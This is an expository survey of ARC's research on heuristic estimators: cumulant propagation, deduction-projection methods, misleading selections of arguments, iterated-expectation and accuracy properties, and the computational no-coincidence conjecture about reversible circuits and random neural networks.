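Christiano and colleagues draw a circuit in which two AND gates that share an input feed an XOR gate. Each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so the method estimates the probability that the XOR gate outputs 1 as (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. The shared input makes the AND gates agree more often than independent gates would, so the true probability is lower, at 25%.

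An argument about a circuit can correct such an estimate by showing which parts vary together. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only if k intermediate bits are all 1, and each bit is 1 half the time. If we know of no relation between the bits, we estimate the probability of outputting 1 as 2⁻ᵏ. If someone then shows that two of the bits are almost always equal, the estimate should roughly double.

For some circuits, the default estimate seems to be about right. SHA-256 is a widely used cryptographic function that turns its input into 256 scrambled bits. If each output bit is 0 half the time, independently of the others, a given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. The chance that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs does so is then about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Random tests could not check these estimates, because detecting an event this rare would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. Christiano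 and colleagues expect that only a major advance in breaking such functions could change the estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ to something like 2⁻¹²⁸.

### From means to cumulants

An arithmetic circuit adds and multiplies ordinary numbers. Christiano and colleagues try to estimate its average output when its inputs z₁, z₂ and so on are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

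*Mean propagation* keeps only an estimate of each gate's mean. For a sum, it adds the two means, which is exact. For a product, it multiplies them, which assumes independence. It therefore returns 0 × 0 = 0 for z₁ times itself, although the mean of z₁² is 1.

*Covariance propagation* also keeps a covariance for every pair of quantities in the circuit, so it can use the exact formula for the mean of a product, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y). For (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), mean propagation returns 0 × 1 = 0. Covariance propagation adds the covariance of 1 that comes from the shared z₂ and returns the correct average of 1.

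The independence assumption now comes in one step later. The algorithm needs the covariance of the new quantity XY with every other quantity W, and that depends on how X, Y and W vary as a group. Covariance propagation assumes that the three have a joint normal distribution, which gives

Cov(XY, W) = E[X] · Cov(Y, W) + E[Y] · Cov(X, W).

Covariance propagation can also give a wrong estimate. Suppose a circuit multiplies z₁ by z₂ to get w, multiplies w by z₁, and multiplies the result by z₂. The output is z₁²z₂², which has an average of 1, but covariance propagation returns 0. No two of z₁, z₂ and w are correlated, so their covariances don't show that w is the product of z₁ and z₂.

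*Cumulants* can record relations of this kind. The first cumulant of a single variable is its mean, and the joint cumulant of two variables is their covariance. For three variables,

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

The cumulant of X, Y and Z is the part of E[XYZ] that their means and covariances do not account for. For z₁, z₂ and w, it equals 1. The cumulant of a larger group is likewise the part of the expected product that the cumulants of smaller groups do not account for.

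In the 2022 version of *cumulant propagation*, an argument is a list of the groups of variables whose cumulants the algorithm should calculate. The algorithm sets every other cumulant to 0, so the presumption of independence covers groups of any size. If the list includes κ(z₁, z₂, w) as well as the covariances, the estimate for z₁²z₂² becomes 1. Short lists also save time, because a circuit with a million gates has about half a trillion pairs of gates, but perhaps only a few of their covariances matter. Christiano and colleagues report that covariance propagation often improved on mean propagation in small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and that higher cumulants helped further, but they published no experiments.

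Cumulant propagation has all the listed properties except respect for proofs. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, let Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) both be 0.9, and suppose that Cov(X, Z) is not on the list. Then

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z).

Setting the missing covariance to 0 gives an estimate of −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. X and Z both follow Y closely, so they must also be correlated with each other. Christiano and colleagues would instead use the maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out one that fits the known figures. Under this distribution, Cov(X, Z) is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42.

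Calculating every covariance also removes the problem but makes the algorithm slower. The same failure occurs with higher cumulants, and Christiano and colleagues know of no remedy that avoids an exponential slowdown. In their example, a single variable has variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100 and an untracked sixth cumulant. If the sixth is set to 0, the estimate for a certain square falls thousands below zero, and no maximum-entropy distribution exists to supply a better value.

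A cruder repair would replace every negative estimate of a square with 0. That breaks linearity, because the estimates for the separate terms of (X − 2Y + Z)² would still add up to −1.2, not 0. It also discards the information that went into the estimate.

### Deduction and projection

Wu's thesis describes a general form of covariance propagation and similar methods, called a *deduction-projection estimator*. It alternates between a deduction step, which calculates the next state exactly, and a projection step, which replaces a state that has become too complicated with a close match from a simpler family. Without the projections, the result would be exact but would usually take too much computation. The designer has to decide what the states represent, which family to use and how to measure closeness.

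In covariance propagation through an MLP, each state is the distribution of the activations in one layer, and the simpler family consists of normal distributions. Wu measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another, so the closest normal distribution is the one with the same means and covariances.

A single ReLU shows how the projection introduces error. If the input is standard normal, half of the outputs are exactly 0, and the output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, both exact up to rounding. The projection then substitutes a normal distribution with that mean and variance, which puts about a quarter of its probability below zero. A second ReLU would not change the true outputs, since none are negative, but the estimator would set the negative values in its normal distribution to zero, raising its estimate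 of the mean to 0.48.

Wu notes that covariance propagation gets less accurate as the activations become less normally distributed. Tracking higher cumulants is one way to improve it, but Wu finds no natural way to interpret that method as projection onto a simpler family of distributions.

Deduction-projection estimators also have no separate input for arguments. Wu suggests that the designer has in effect built the arguments into the choice of family and projection. This makes each estimator practical for a particular kind of quantity, but gives up the idea of a single estimator that could weigh any argument about any quantity.

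### Misleading selections of true facts

A person can mislead a heuristic estimator by choosing which true facts to supply, whereas a correct proof is correct whatever the motive behind it. Suppose X is the sum of a million terms, each +1 or −1, with no visible pattern. The default estimate is 0, and the true sum is probably within about two thousand of that. When someone calculates a term, the estimator should add its value to the estimate. Someone who calculates only the +1 terms can therefore push the estimate up to about 500,000, or down to about −500,000 by calculating only the −1 terms. Once the estimator has received all the +1 terms, its estimate gets back close to the true sum only after it has also received most of the −1 terms.

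Christiano and colleagues examine several possible defences and find that none works in general:

- Waiting for more arguments fails for some infinite sums whose terms shrink slowly. The sum has a finite value, but there are always enough terms of one sign left to move the estimate as far as the arguer likes.
- A debate between opponents can favour one side. If a third of the terms are positive and twice as large as the negative ones, each argument for a high value has more effect than a reply. The estimate can then grow without limit while the true sum is finite.
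- A proof that X lies between −1 and 1 does not always help either. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity with these bounds whose estimate arguers can swing from one end to the other forever.

A person who knew how the arguer had chosen the facts could correct for the selection, but a heuristic estimator receives only the arguments. Christiano and colleagues think this problem affects only badly behaved quantities. They concede that the entire project would be in question if cherry-picking could keep estimates of ordinary quantities from converging.

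An estimator can also accept too many kinds of argument. The mathematician Harald Cramér modelled the primes as a random set that contains each number n with probability 1/ln n. To estimate the number of twin primes correctly, one has to add facts to this model, such as the fact that every prime above 2 is odd. But Christiano and colleagues warn that letting an argument add any true property of the primes, and then treat the primes as a random set with that property, would allow arbitrary conclusions.

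For example, someone could submit the statement "either the members of the set below one million are exactly the primes below one million, or no two members between one million and ten million differ by 2". This is true of the primes because they satisfy the first part. But a random set is far more likely to satisfy the second part than to match every prime below one million, so nearly every random set that satisfies the statement does so through the second part. The estimator would therefore estimate that there are no twin primes between one million and ten million, when there are more than 50,000 pairs.

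### The open problem

Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that accepts good informal arguments and rejects spurious ones, but they have no definition of "spurious". Instead they collect cases in which an informal argument supports an estimate μ of some quantity X, and in which a large revision would be a major surprise. The estimator should accept a formal version π of the argument such that

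Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ for every set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ that includes π.

Once the estimator has π, further arguments should not move its estimate far from μ, however they are chosen. Anyone could pass this test on known cases by writing the answers into the program, so Christiano and colleagues planned to judge proposals on a private collection of cases.

They also want the estimator to be *deductive*, meaning that it should estimate a quantity from its structure, without assuming that unseen cases resemble those it has seen. Monte Carlo sampling counts as a heuristic estimator under the bare definition, but it doesn't explain why a circuit usually outputs 1. Wu illustrates the difference with an estimator that is given a circuit's output on 100 inputs. If the circuit has 20 input bits and all 100 outputs are 1, sampling suggests an average close to 1. A deductive estimator that started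 at 0.5 would move only to about 0.50005, because it has been given the outputs for only 100 of about a million inputs and no reason to expect the others to be similar.

Some evidence suggests that informal arguments of the right kind are common. Christiano and colleagues sampled from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They advise against taking this figure too seriously, because they had no formal standard and were judging their own arguments. The figure also reflects mathematicians' skill at picking out the correlations that matter, which a formal estimator could not rely on.

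In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Neyman later studied linearity and respect for proofs in boolean circuits, and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. In his 2025 thesis, Wu wrote that researchers still lacked a satisfactory list of properties for a universal estimator and were even further from constructing one.

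## What heuristic estimation keeps and changes from logical uncertainty

Logical inductors and heuristic estimators both assign numbers to quantities that logic determines but nobody has calculated. For example, both should give a probability of one in ten that a distant digit of π is a 7. They differ in their inputs and in the standards used to judge them.

| | Logical induction | Heuristic estimation |
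|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | The truth of every sentence in a formal language | The value of one expression, often a computation's average output |
| What it receives | A growing list of theorems | A set of arguments about that expression |
| What makes an estimate good | No efficient trader can exploit the prices | The estimates fit together and reflect the arguments |
| Learning from past cases | Allowed, and central to the method | Excluded from the deductive kind that ARC wants |
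| When the guarantees apply | In the limit | For every set of arguments, if such an estimator exists |

A method that estimates quantities can also estimate whether statements are true, because the probability of a statement is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Christiano and colleagues define their estimator for statements first and then use this connection to extend it to quantities. The extension suits neural networks, where people usually want to estimate an average.

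The change in inputs matters more. Suppose someone gives a logical inductor the heuristic argument that there are about 8,248 twin prime pairs below a million. The inductor has no direct way to take in an argument that is not a proof, though its deductive process will eventually list the true count as a theorem. Christiano and colleagues make this objection to the earlier theories in general. Those systems would not revise the probability of the twin prime conjecture in response to the heuristic argument for it, although they would eventually learn to give weight to such arguments once those arguments had predicted well. This could happen in a logical inductor's market if a trader used the same method to forecast the number of pairs in successive ranges and grew richer as theorems settled the counts.

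Mathematicians are in much the same position as that market, since they trust these arguments partly for their past success. ARC wants to write down what the successful arguments have in common. Similarly, a neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true might become a good heuristic estimator, but Christiano and colleagues want to understand what such a network learns, which a description of its training would not explain.

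The two theories also have different standards for a good estimator. A logical inductor must not be exploitable by any efficient trader, and Kosoy's optimal estimators must have errors that no efficient function can detect. A heuristic estimator only has to take proper account of the arguments it is given. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* draws a similar contrast with work from 2015 and 2016 by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who looked for estimates that would look reasonable to a large class of observers fixed in advance. In a heuristic estimator, the arguments play the role of the observers. Because it only has to satisfy a short list of them, it may be able to handle a much wider range. The drawback is that its estimates are only as sophisticated as the arguments it is given, and somebody else has to find those.

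Christiano and colleagues expect realistic reasoning to combine learning from past cases with deduction, as a doctor might combine knowledge of how a disease develops with a patient's test results. They concentrate on deduction because they think that researchers have done less to formalize it and that it is more likely to follow simple general rules.

A probability of 1 also means something different in the two theories. A logical inductor's probability for an undecidable statement stays below 1 even in the limit, whereas a heuristic estimator can assign a probability of 1 immediately and lower it to 0 when someone points out a correlation. Anyone who used the estimator's probability to decide how far to trust a machine would have to account separately for the chance of such a revision.

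Logical induction is a finished theory, but its guarantees apply only in the limit, so they are of little use in practice. ARC wants an efficient estimator with properties that hold for every set of arguments, however small. So far this is only a specification, and no estimator is known to meet it. Even one that did could still be far from the truth about a given quantity, because the properties are mostly requirements for consistency.

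### How far the descent goes

Christiano worked on both logical uncertainty and heuristic estimation. The 2022 paper that introduced heuristic estimators cites his 2014 report on logical uncertainty in an appendix, among methods that never give a sentence probability 0 unless they find a disproof. Christiano and colleagues call this principle reasonable, but they ask whether it is fundamental and whether every sentence really has some chance of being true for no reason.

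The same paper gives little support to the idea that heuristic estimation grew out of logical induction. Christiano and colleagues discuss formal theories of logical uncertainty under related work, among kinds of reasoning that are "distinct from heuristic arguments, but close enough to be worth distinguishing". The closest earlier work they know of is Tao's blog post about number theory. They think theories of inductive reasoning may help clarify the standards for judging an estimator but do not supply an estimator.

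ARC still uses the language of betting. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), published on ARC's website, Mike Winer explains subjective probability as the best guess of "a smart but still computationally bounded gambler" about an empirical or logical fact. The gambler might give a political party a 52% chance of winning the next election and the trillionth digit of π a 50% chance of being even, and see no correlation between the two. The gambler might also see a positive correlation between two unproved conjectures in complexity theory, though Winer allows that reasonable people can disagree about its size. This gambler resembles the bettors in Good's and Savage's work. But Winer uses the gambler to explain the term "subjective probability", and none of the six properties of a heuristic estimator mentions a bet. He traces ARC's current work on matching sampling back to heuristic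 estimation.

The evidence therefore suggests that the question behind heuristic estimation and one of the people working on it came from logical uncertainty, but little of its method did. Its central rule came from number theory, and its model of a formal system came from proof checking.

Heuristic estimation leaves out the part of logical uncertainty that concerned agents. MIRI's researchers wanted to describe how a reliable agent should reason, including about the consequences of its own plans. The properties ARC proposes for a heuristic estimator do not refer to actions or goals. Christiano and colleagues state that they are mainly interested in using heuristic arguments to reason about neural networks, and that they do not expect these arguments to capture how the networks themselves reason. A heuristic estimator is thus a tool for inspecting an AI system from outside.

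Christiano and colleagues discuss self-reference mainly in a speculative appendix. They consider a sentence which states that further arguments can lower the estimator's estimate of that same sentence to 0, whatever arguments it has already received. They expect every argument for the sentence to be met by a counterargument that points out the resulting high estimate, so the estimate oscillates forever. By contrast, a logical inductor's price for a comparable sentence about its own prices converges to a limit. Christiano and colleagues accept the oscillation because they think that allowing it can avoid most of the paradoxes of self-reference.

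Christiano and colleagues also ask whether an estimator could trust itself. Löb's theorem, from 1955, limits what proof systems can do here. A system can prove "if this system proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ, so it cannot prove in advance that its proofs would be correct on questions it has not settled. An estimator might escape this limit. If it received an argument that a persuasive case for X being large exists, but not the case itself, it could raise its estimate of X and lower it again later, without ever having to accept the strict implication in Löb's theorem. Christiano and colleagues advise most readers to skip this part, since nobody can test such a rule without a working estimator.

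### Predicting one's own errors

Work on heuristic estimation did return, in a precise form, to the question of whether a reasoner can predict changes in its own estimates. A Bayesian reasoner cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower an estimate, because it would already have made the change. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a version of this for logical inductors, whose current prices come to match their expectations of later prices. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, by Neyman, Christiano and three co-authors, proposes a similar requirement for heuristic estimators, called the *principle of unpredictable errors*.

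The paper writes G(Y | Π), with G for "guesser", for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. In its simplest form, the principle is

G( Y − G(Y | π) | π ) = 0.

The inner G estimates Y from the argument π. The outer G uses the same argument to estimate the error in that estimate, and this second estimate should be zero.

In an example from the paper, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each of the twenty digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its expected value is 4.5 and the estimate of Y is 90. Calculating the first digit gives 5, which changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The second digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

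Now go back to the start and ask what the estimate will be once π₁₀₁ has arrived. If the first digit is d, the new estimate will be d + 85.5. That could be anything from 85.5 to 94.5, and the average over the ten possible digits is 90, which is the present estimate. The paper calls this property *iterated estimation*. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ contained in it,

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

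The outer G here must not carry out the calculations in Π that are missing from Π′. If it did, it would return 90.5, the estimate of an observer who already knew the digit.

A second property, *error orthogonality*, is stricter about what the estimator should already have taken into account. For any quantities X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

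The error in the estimate of Y should be uncorrelated with any estimate the estimator could have made from the same arguments or fewer.

The digthe example also illustrates this. Let X be the first digit, let Π and Π₁ both consist of π₁₀₁, and let Π₂ be empty. Given X, a sensible estimator estimates Y as X + 85.5. Its error is the sum of the other nineteen digits minus 85.5. This error averages zero whatever X is, so its product with X also averages zero.

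Suppose instead that an estimator received π₁₀₁ but stayed at 90. Its error would still average zero before anyone knew the digit. But the error would include the term X − 4.5, and the average of (X − 4.5) · X over the ten digits is 8.25, not zero. An observer who saw a high first digit could predict that the estimate of Y was too low. Adding X − 4.5 to the estimate removes the correlation and gives X + 85.5, the sensible estimate. An estimator that ignores information it has received can therefore pass a test of its average error but fail error orthogonality.

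Both properties have a weakness that comes from the nested G. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation with a special rule that returns G(Y | Π′) whenever it has to estimate G(Y | Π) from a smaller set of arguments Π′. This would make the equation true without making any estimate more sensible. Neyman and his co-authors do not know whether this rule would still work for an estimator that also had to be linear and respect proofs.

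The nested G also makes the properties hard to use when searching for an estimator. Researchers would like a property that determines the answers to simple questions, but even the simplest equation that follows from either property contains the estimator's own code, which nobody has written yet.

### Averaging errors over many problems

To avoid the nesting, Neyman and his co-authors replace the outer G with an ordinary average over a chosen distribution D of problems. An estimator f is *X-accurate* over D if

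E[ (Y − f(Y)) · X ] = 0,

where the average runs over problems Y drawn from D, and X is a predictor, a quantity that one can calculate efficiently for each problem. If X is always 1, the condition requires the errors to average zero. If X is f itself, the estimator is *self-accurate*, and multiplying it by a constant cannot improve it. In general, an X-accurate estimator has the smallest mean squared error that anyone could reach by adding a multiple of X to it.

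Suppose each problem has the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables. The estimator 3c₂ omits the first term. Its error, 2c₁, averages zero and is uncorrelated with 3c₂, so the estimator passes both of those tests. But the error times c₁ averages 2, so the estimator is not c₁-accurate. Adding 2c₁ would make it exact.

Kosoy imposed the same kind of condition on optimal estimators, but with respect to every efficient function, while ARC applies it to the predictors behind a given set of arguments. Accuracy also gives a definite meaning to combining arguments. If one argument supports the estimate X₁ and another supports X₂, the combined estimate should be accurate with respect to both. Linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of X₁ and X₂ with the smallest mean squared error, always produces such an estimate. Finding the weights, however, requires knowing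 how strongly X₁ and X₂ correlate across D.

The paper tests this on the expected product of several jointly normal variables with mean 0. For four variables, a theorem from 1918 gives

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = σ₁₂σ₃₄ + σ₁₃σ₂₄ + σ₁₄σ₂₃,

where σ₁₂ is the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂, and so on. There is one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Call the three terms a, b and c. With twenty variables there are about 655 million terms, so an argument might add up only some of them, chosen so that the partial sum is quick to calculate.

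Suppose that one argument supplies a + b and another supplies b + c. Adding the two partial sums would count b twice. If D draws the covariances independently from a standard normal distribution, then a, b and c are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Regression multiplies each partial sum by 2/3, which gives

(2/3)(a + b) + (2/3)(b + c) = (2/3)a + (4/3)b + (2/3)c.

The error is (a − b + c)/3, which is uncorrelated with both partial sums. The mean squared error is 1/3, compared with 1 for either argument alone. The factor of 2/3 depends on how much the two sums overlap. It would be 1 if they had no terms in common and 1/2 if they were identical.

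With many variables, the overlap is hard to calculate. Neyman and his co-authors show how to turn a logical formula into two partial sums that share exactly one term for each way of making the formula true. A program that could always calculate the overlap efficiently could therefore count the solutions of any such formula. This counting problem is #P-hard, and complexity theorists believe no efficient program can solve it. So we shouldn't expect any efficient program to find the exact regression weights for every pair of arguments, even though each partial sum is easy to calculate separately.

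This result covers only exact, linear combinations of two estimates. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that more complicated combinations fail too. An approximate version often works. It draws random terms from the first sum, checks what fraction also occur in the second, and uses that fraction in the regression. This method becomes too slow when the sums are nearly identical, such as two enormous sums that differ by a single term. A standard variant of regression would probably remove the delay, but Neyman and his co-authors believe the resulting estimator might no longer be approximately self-accurate.

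### Corrections that multiply

A different difficulty comes up with the *permanent* of a square matrix. To calculate it, one chooses an entry from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products for all possible choices. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The calculation is infeasible for large matrices, but the presumption of independence gives three quick estimates. The row estimate picks an entry at random from each row and ignores the rule about columns. The column estimate picks an entry at random from each column and ignores the rule about rows. The matrix estimate picks entries at random from the whole matrix and ignores both rules.

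A 3 × 3 matrix with a 10 in one corner and zeros everywhere else has a permanent of 0. Its row and column estimates are also 0, because some rows and columns contain only zeros. The matrix estimate uses only the average entry, 10/9, and gives 6 × (10/9)³, or about 8.2. If D consists of matrices with standard normal entries, regression adds positive multiples of the row and column estimates and subtracts a multiple of the matrix estimate. For this matrix it gives about −2.5, although a matrix without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

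A poor first estimate would not matter if an argument could repair it. Someone should be able to point out that the entries are not negative, and the estimator should respond with a sensible value. Neyman and his co-authors know of no natural way to do this while keeping the estimator accurate. They do know a natural way to combine the three estimates for matrices without negative entries:

row estimate × column estimate / matrix estimate.

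This method starts from the matrix estimate and multiplies it by one correction for the rule about rows and another for the rule about columns, much as the twin-prime estimate is multiplied by a factor for each prime. In the example it gives 0, the correct answer. But its errors do not average to zero over any natural distribution that Neyman and his co-authors know of, so it fails the accuracy test.

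How much this counts against accuracy depends on how far one trusts the multiplied corrections, and their record is mixed. Christiano and colleagues used the same formula in 2022 to estimate the total weight of all the round trips through a network of points, where a trip's weight is the product of the numbers on its links. The formula was more accurate than the simpler estimates for many kinds of network, but much less accurate than the crudest estimate for some in which a few links had very large numbers. It treated "one link out of every point" and "one link into every point" as independent conditions, but they are correlated because picking the same link twice breaks both. Correcting for repeated links typically made the estimate significantly better than those based on outgoing or incoming links alone. The accuracy of the multiplied corrections therefore also depends on which correlations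 someone has noticed.

A more basic problem is that accuracy makes the estimate of one particular permanent depend on the choice of D, which determines the other matrices to average over. The estimate should depend only on that matrix and the arguments about it. Kosoy's estimators have the same problem when estimating a single digit of π. Neyman and his co-authors consider this dependence perhaps the greatest weakness of the approach, and they conclude that accuracy cannot replace the two properties that involve nested estimates.

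Heuristic estimation keeps linearity and respect for proofs, neither of which depends on a distribution. Neyman had already found an algorithm that satisfies both properties for boolean circuits. It lists every constraint that the properties place on the estimates, then uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find estimates that meet them. But these estimates can change when an argument with no useful information is added, so the two properties still allow unreasonable estimators. Neyman and his co-authors think it plausible that one more formal property would exclude such estimators, but they had no candidate they found satisfactory.

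## The principle that surprising facts have reasons

A heuristic estimator's bad default estimate can be corrected only if somebody finds the right argument. For twin primes, the corrections came from divisibility by 2, 3 and the other primes. Nothing so far guarantees that a correction always exists. ARC's reasons for expecting one come from the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks what it means to call an unproved statement "probably true" when it is already either true or false. One of his examples is the claim that π is normal. Nobody has even ruled out that every digit of π beyond some point is a 0 or a 1. Gowers is still confident that π is normal because he thinks any bias in its digits would need an explanation, and almost any explanation he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first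 million digits. Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits, and no such bias has appeared.

Inferring that a bias has an explanation relies on what Gowers calls the *no-coincidence principle*, the principle that whenever a mathematical fact looks like an outrageous coincidence, something explains it. He bases it on mathematical experience and limits it to sufficiently natural statements. He also suggests that greater coincidences are, on average, easier to explain.

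A reason in this sense need not be a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a 2025 post by Eric Neyman, gives an example from the primes. In a certain sense, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand informally why this is, but their only proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the primes.

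Even a pattern that has a reason may not continue. Gowers points to the number e^(π√163), which is 262537412640768743.99999999999925 to fourteen decimal places. Anyone who stopped after twelve places could take it for a whole number. It is the sum of 640320³, 744 and some extremely small terms, which explains both why it is so close to a whole number and why it is not one.

ARC needs the principle because a trained network's loss on its training data is surprisingly low, far below a random network's. If that could happen for no reason, there might be no explanation to find, and a method that depends on explanations would fail however well researchers designed it. ARC accepts that a heuristic argument can give the wrong answer. It claims, as Winer puts it in his 2026 overview of ARC's research, that when this happens, a more sophisticated argument exists that would explain the failure.

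### A conjecture about reversible circuits

Neyman's post turns the principle into a mathematical conjecture about *reversible circuits*. These are boolean circuits in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so the circuit can also run backwards. One such gate takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1.

The circuit C takes 3n bits as input and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a verification algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that receives a reversible circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

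- for every C that has property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C with V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

"Polynomial" means the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. Neyman suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates each, with random wiring and each gate picked at random from the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits.

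Property P would be an outrageous coincidence if the circuit scrambled its inputs like a random shuffle. Suppose n is 20, so the circuit has 60 input bits. About a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and each would have about a one in a million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros. We would expect about a million such cases. The probability of none at all is about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 20 is around 2^(−1.5 million).

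Some circuits have property P for a reason that is obvious from their structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure that a short piece of advice can describe, and that most random circuits have no such structure.

The principle covers only coincidences that are too unlikely for the number of chances they had. Hilton, another ARC researcher, uses a counting argument to answer the objection that many mathematical facts have no interesting reason. For example, some program with a 15,000-bit description halts after exactly 100 steps, and the only explanation may be that it does. Hilton's argument is easier to see with shorter descriptions. About a thousand possibilities have ten-bit descriptions, so if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur, and none of those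 needs a reason.

Property P meets this standard once n is large enough. With n = 20, a circuit of the suggested size takes fewer than 300,000 bits to describe, so there are fewer than 2^300,000 such circuits, far too few for even one to have property P by luck. With n = 10, there are enough circuits, relative to how improbable property P is, that some should have it by luck.

ARC reached this version after two others had failed. In the first, the circuits had a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the output is always 1. But many natural kinds of deep random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so the property was not surprising. A verifier could also succeed without advice by running the circuit on a few inputs. In the second, the circuits had 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that they never output all zeros. Sampling no longer helped, because an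 all-zero output could be too rare to find, but random circuits still tended to be constant. This version uses random reversible circuits, which avoid the problem because they behave much more like random functions.

### Weaker than a proof

The verifier V may accept some circuits that lack property P. Neyman describes a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ different cases matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has P. The advice "the first n bits do nothing" must therefore be enough for V to accept, even though most circuits that fit it lack P. This advice is a heuristic argument that P may well hold, and V is a limited version of the argument checker that Christiano and colleagues wanted in 2022.

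This tolerance separates the conjecture from the statement NP = coNP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and coNP contains those in which every "no" has one. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is a coNP problem, because a single input that violates P proves that the circuit lacks it. The problem is also as hard as any in coNP. For any circuit D with n input bits, one can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits alone when D outputs 1 and flips them when D outputs 0. This new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1.

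If the verifier had to reject every circuit without property P, and not just 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, and ARC agrees. But rejecting 99% of random circuits is much easier. For example, a verifier could count the gates of each type and accept any circuit whose proportions would be unusual for a random circuit, without checking whether it has property P.

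Many theoretical computer scientists nevertheless think the conjecture is false. A refutation would have to show that every possible verifier either rejects some circuit with property P, whatever short advice it gets, or accepts more than 1% of random circuits when given suitable advice for each. Presenting a family of circuits with a short proof that they all have property P would not be enough, because the proof itself could serve as the advice. Neyman notes that a refutation could still show indirectly that every verifier rejects some circuit with property P, without identifying which.

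Refuting the conjecture would also prove that NP and coNP differ, which is a famous open problem. If they were equal, a perfect verifier would exist, and the conjecture would be true as long as property P is rare among random circuits. Proving the conjecture looks no easier. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot decide it even if it is true, because they probably cannot rule out that some circuit has property P by chance.

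The evidence so far is indirect. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments, small reversible circuits with property P had very obvious structure that explained the property. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the argument from improbability applies only to larger circuits.

ARC has said that it would take a refutation of the conjecture seriously. A refutation might lead ARC to stop believing that neural networks are explainable and to change its research direction, unless it exploited a flaw in the wording and had nothing to do with explanations. ARC thinks it more likely that the conjecture is true for an uninteresting reason, such as a verifier whose advice does not describe structure.

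### Random networks as a baseline

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random neural networks that could replace the circuits. A suitable network must give nearly independent outputs on different inputs, because otherwise a property like P might not be surprising.

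They consider wide networks with normally distributed random weights, scaled so that the variance of the numbers entering each unit stays the same from layer to layer. Take two inputs, and let k be the correlation between the numbers that they send into the same unit. (A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it is 1 if the numbers always rise and fall together in proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.) In a very wide network, the correlation at the next layer depends only on k and on the nonlinear function σ:

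next k = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where z, z₁ and z₂ are standard normal variables, and z₁ and z₂ have correlation k. If k is 0, the top of the fraction is the square of σ's average. So unless σ averages zero, even unrelated inputs become correlated after one layer.

The ReLU's average output is about 0.40. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, one ReLU layer raises it to 0.61 and the next to 0.68. The correlation approaches 1 with more layers, so a deep random ReLU network responds in nearly the same way to all inputs of the same size. Subtracting 0.40 from the ReLU's output reverses this, and the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.43 and then to 0.36. Tanh, an S-shaped curve, needs no such adjustment because it is symmetric about zero.

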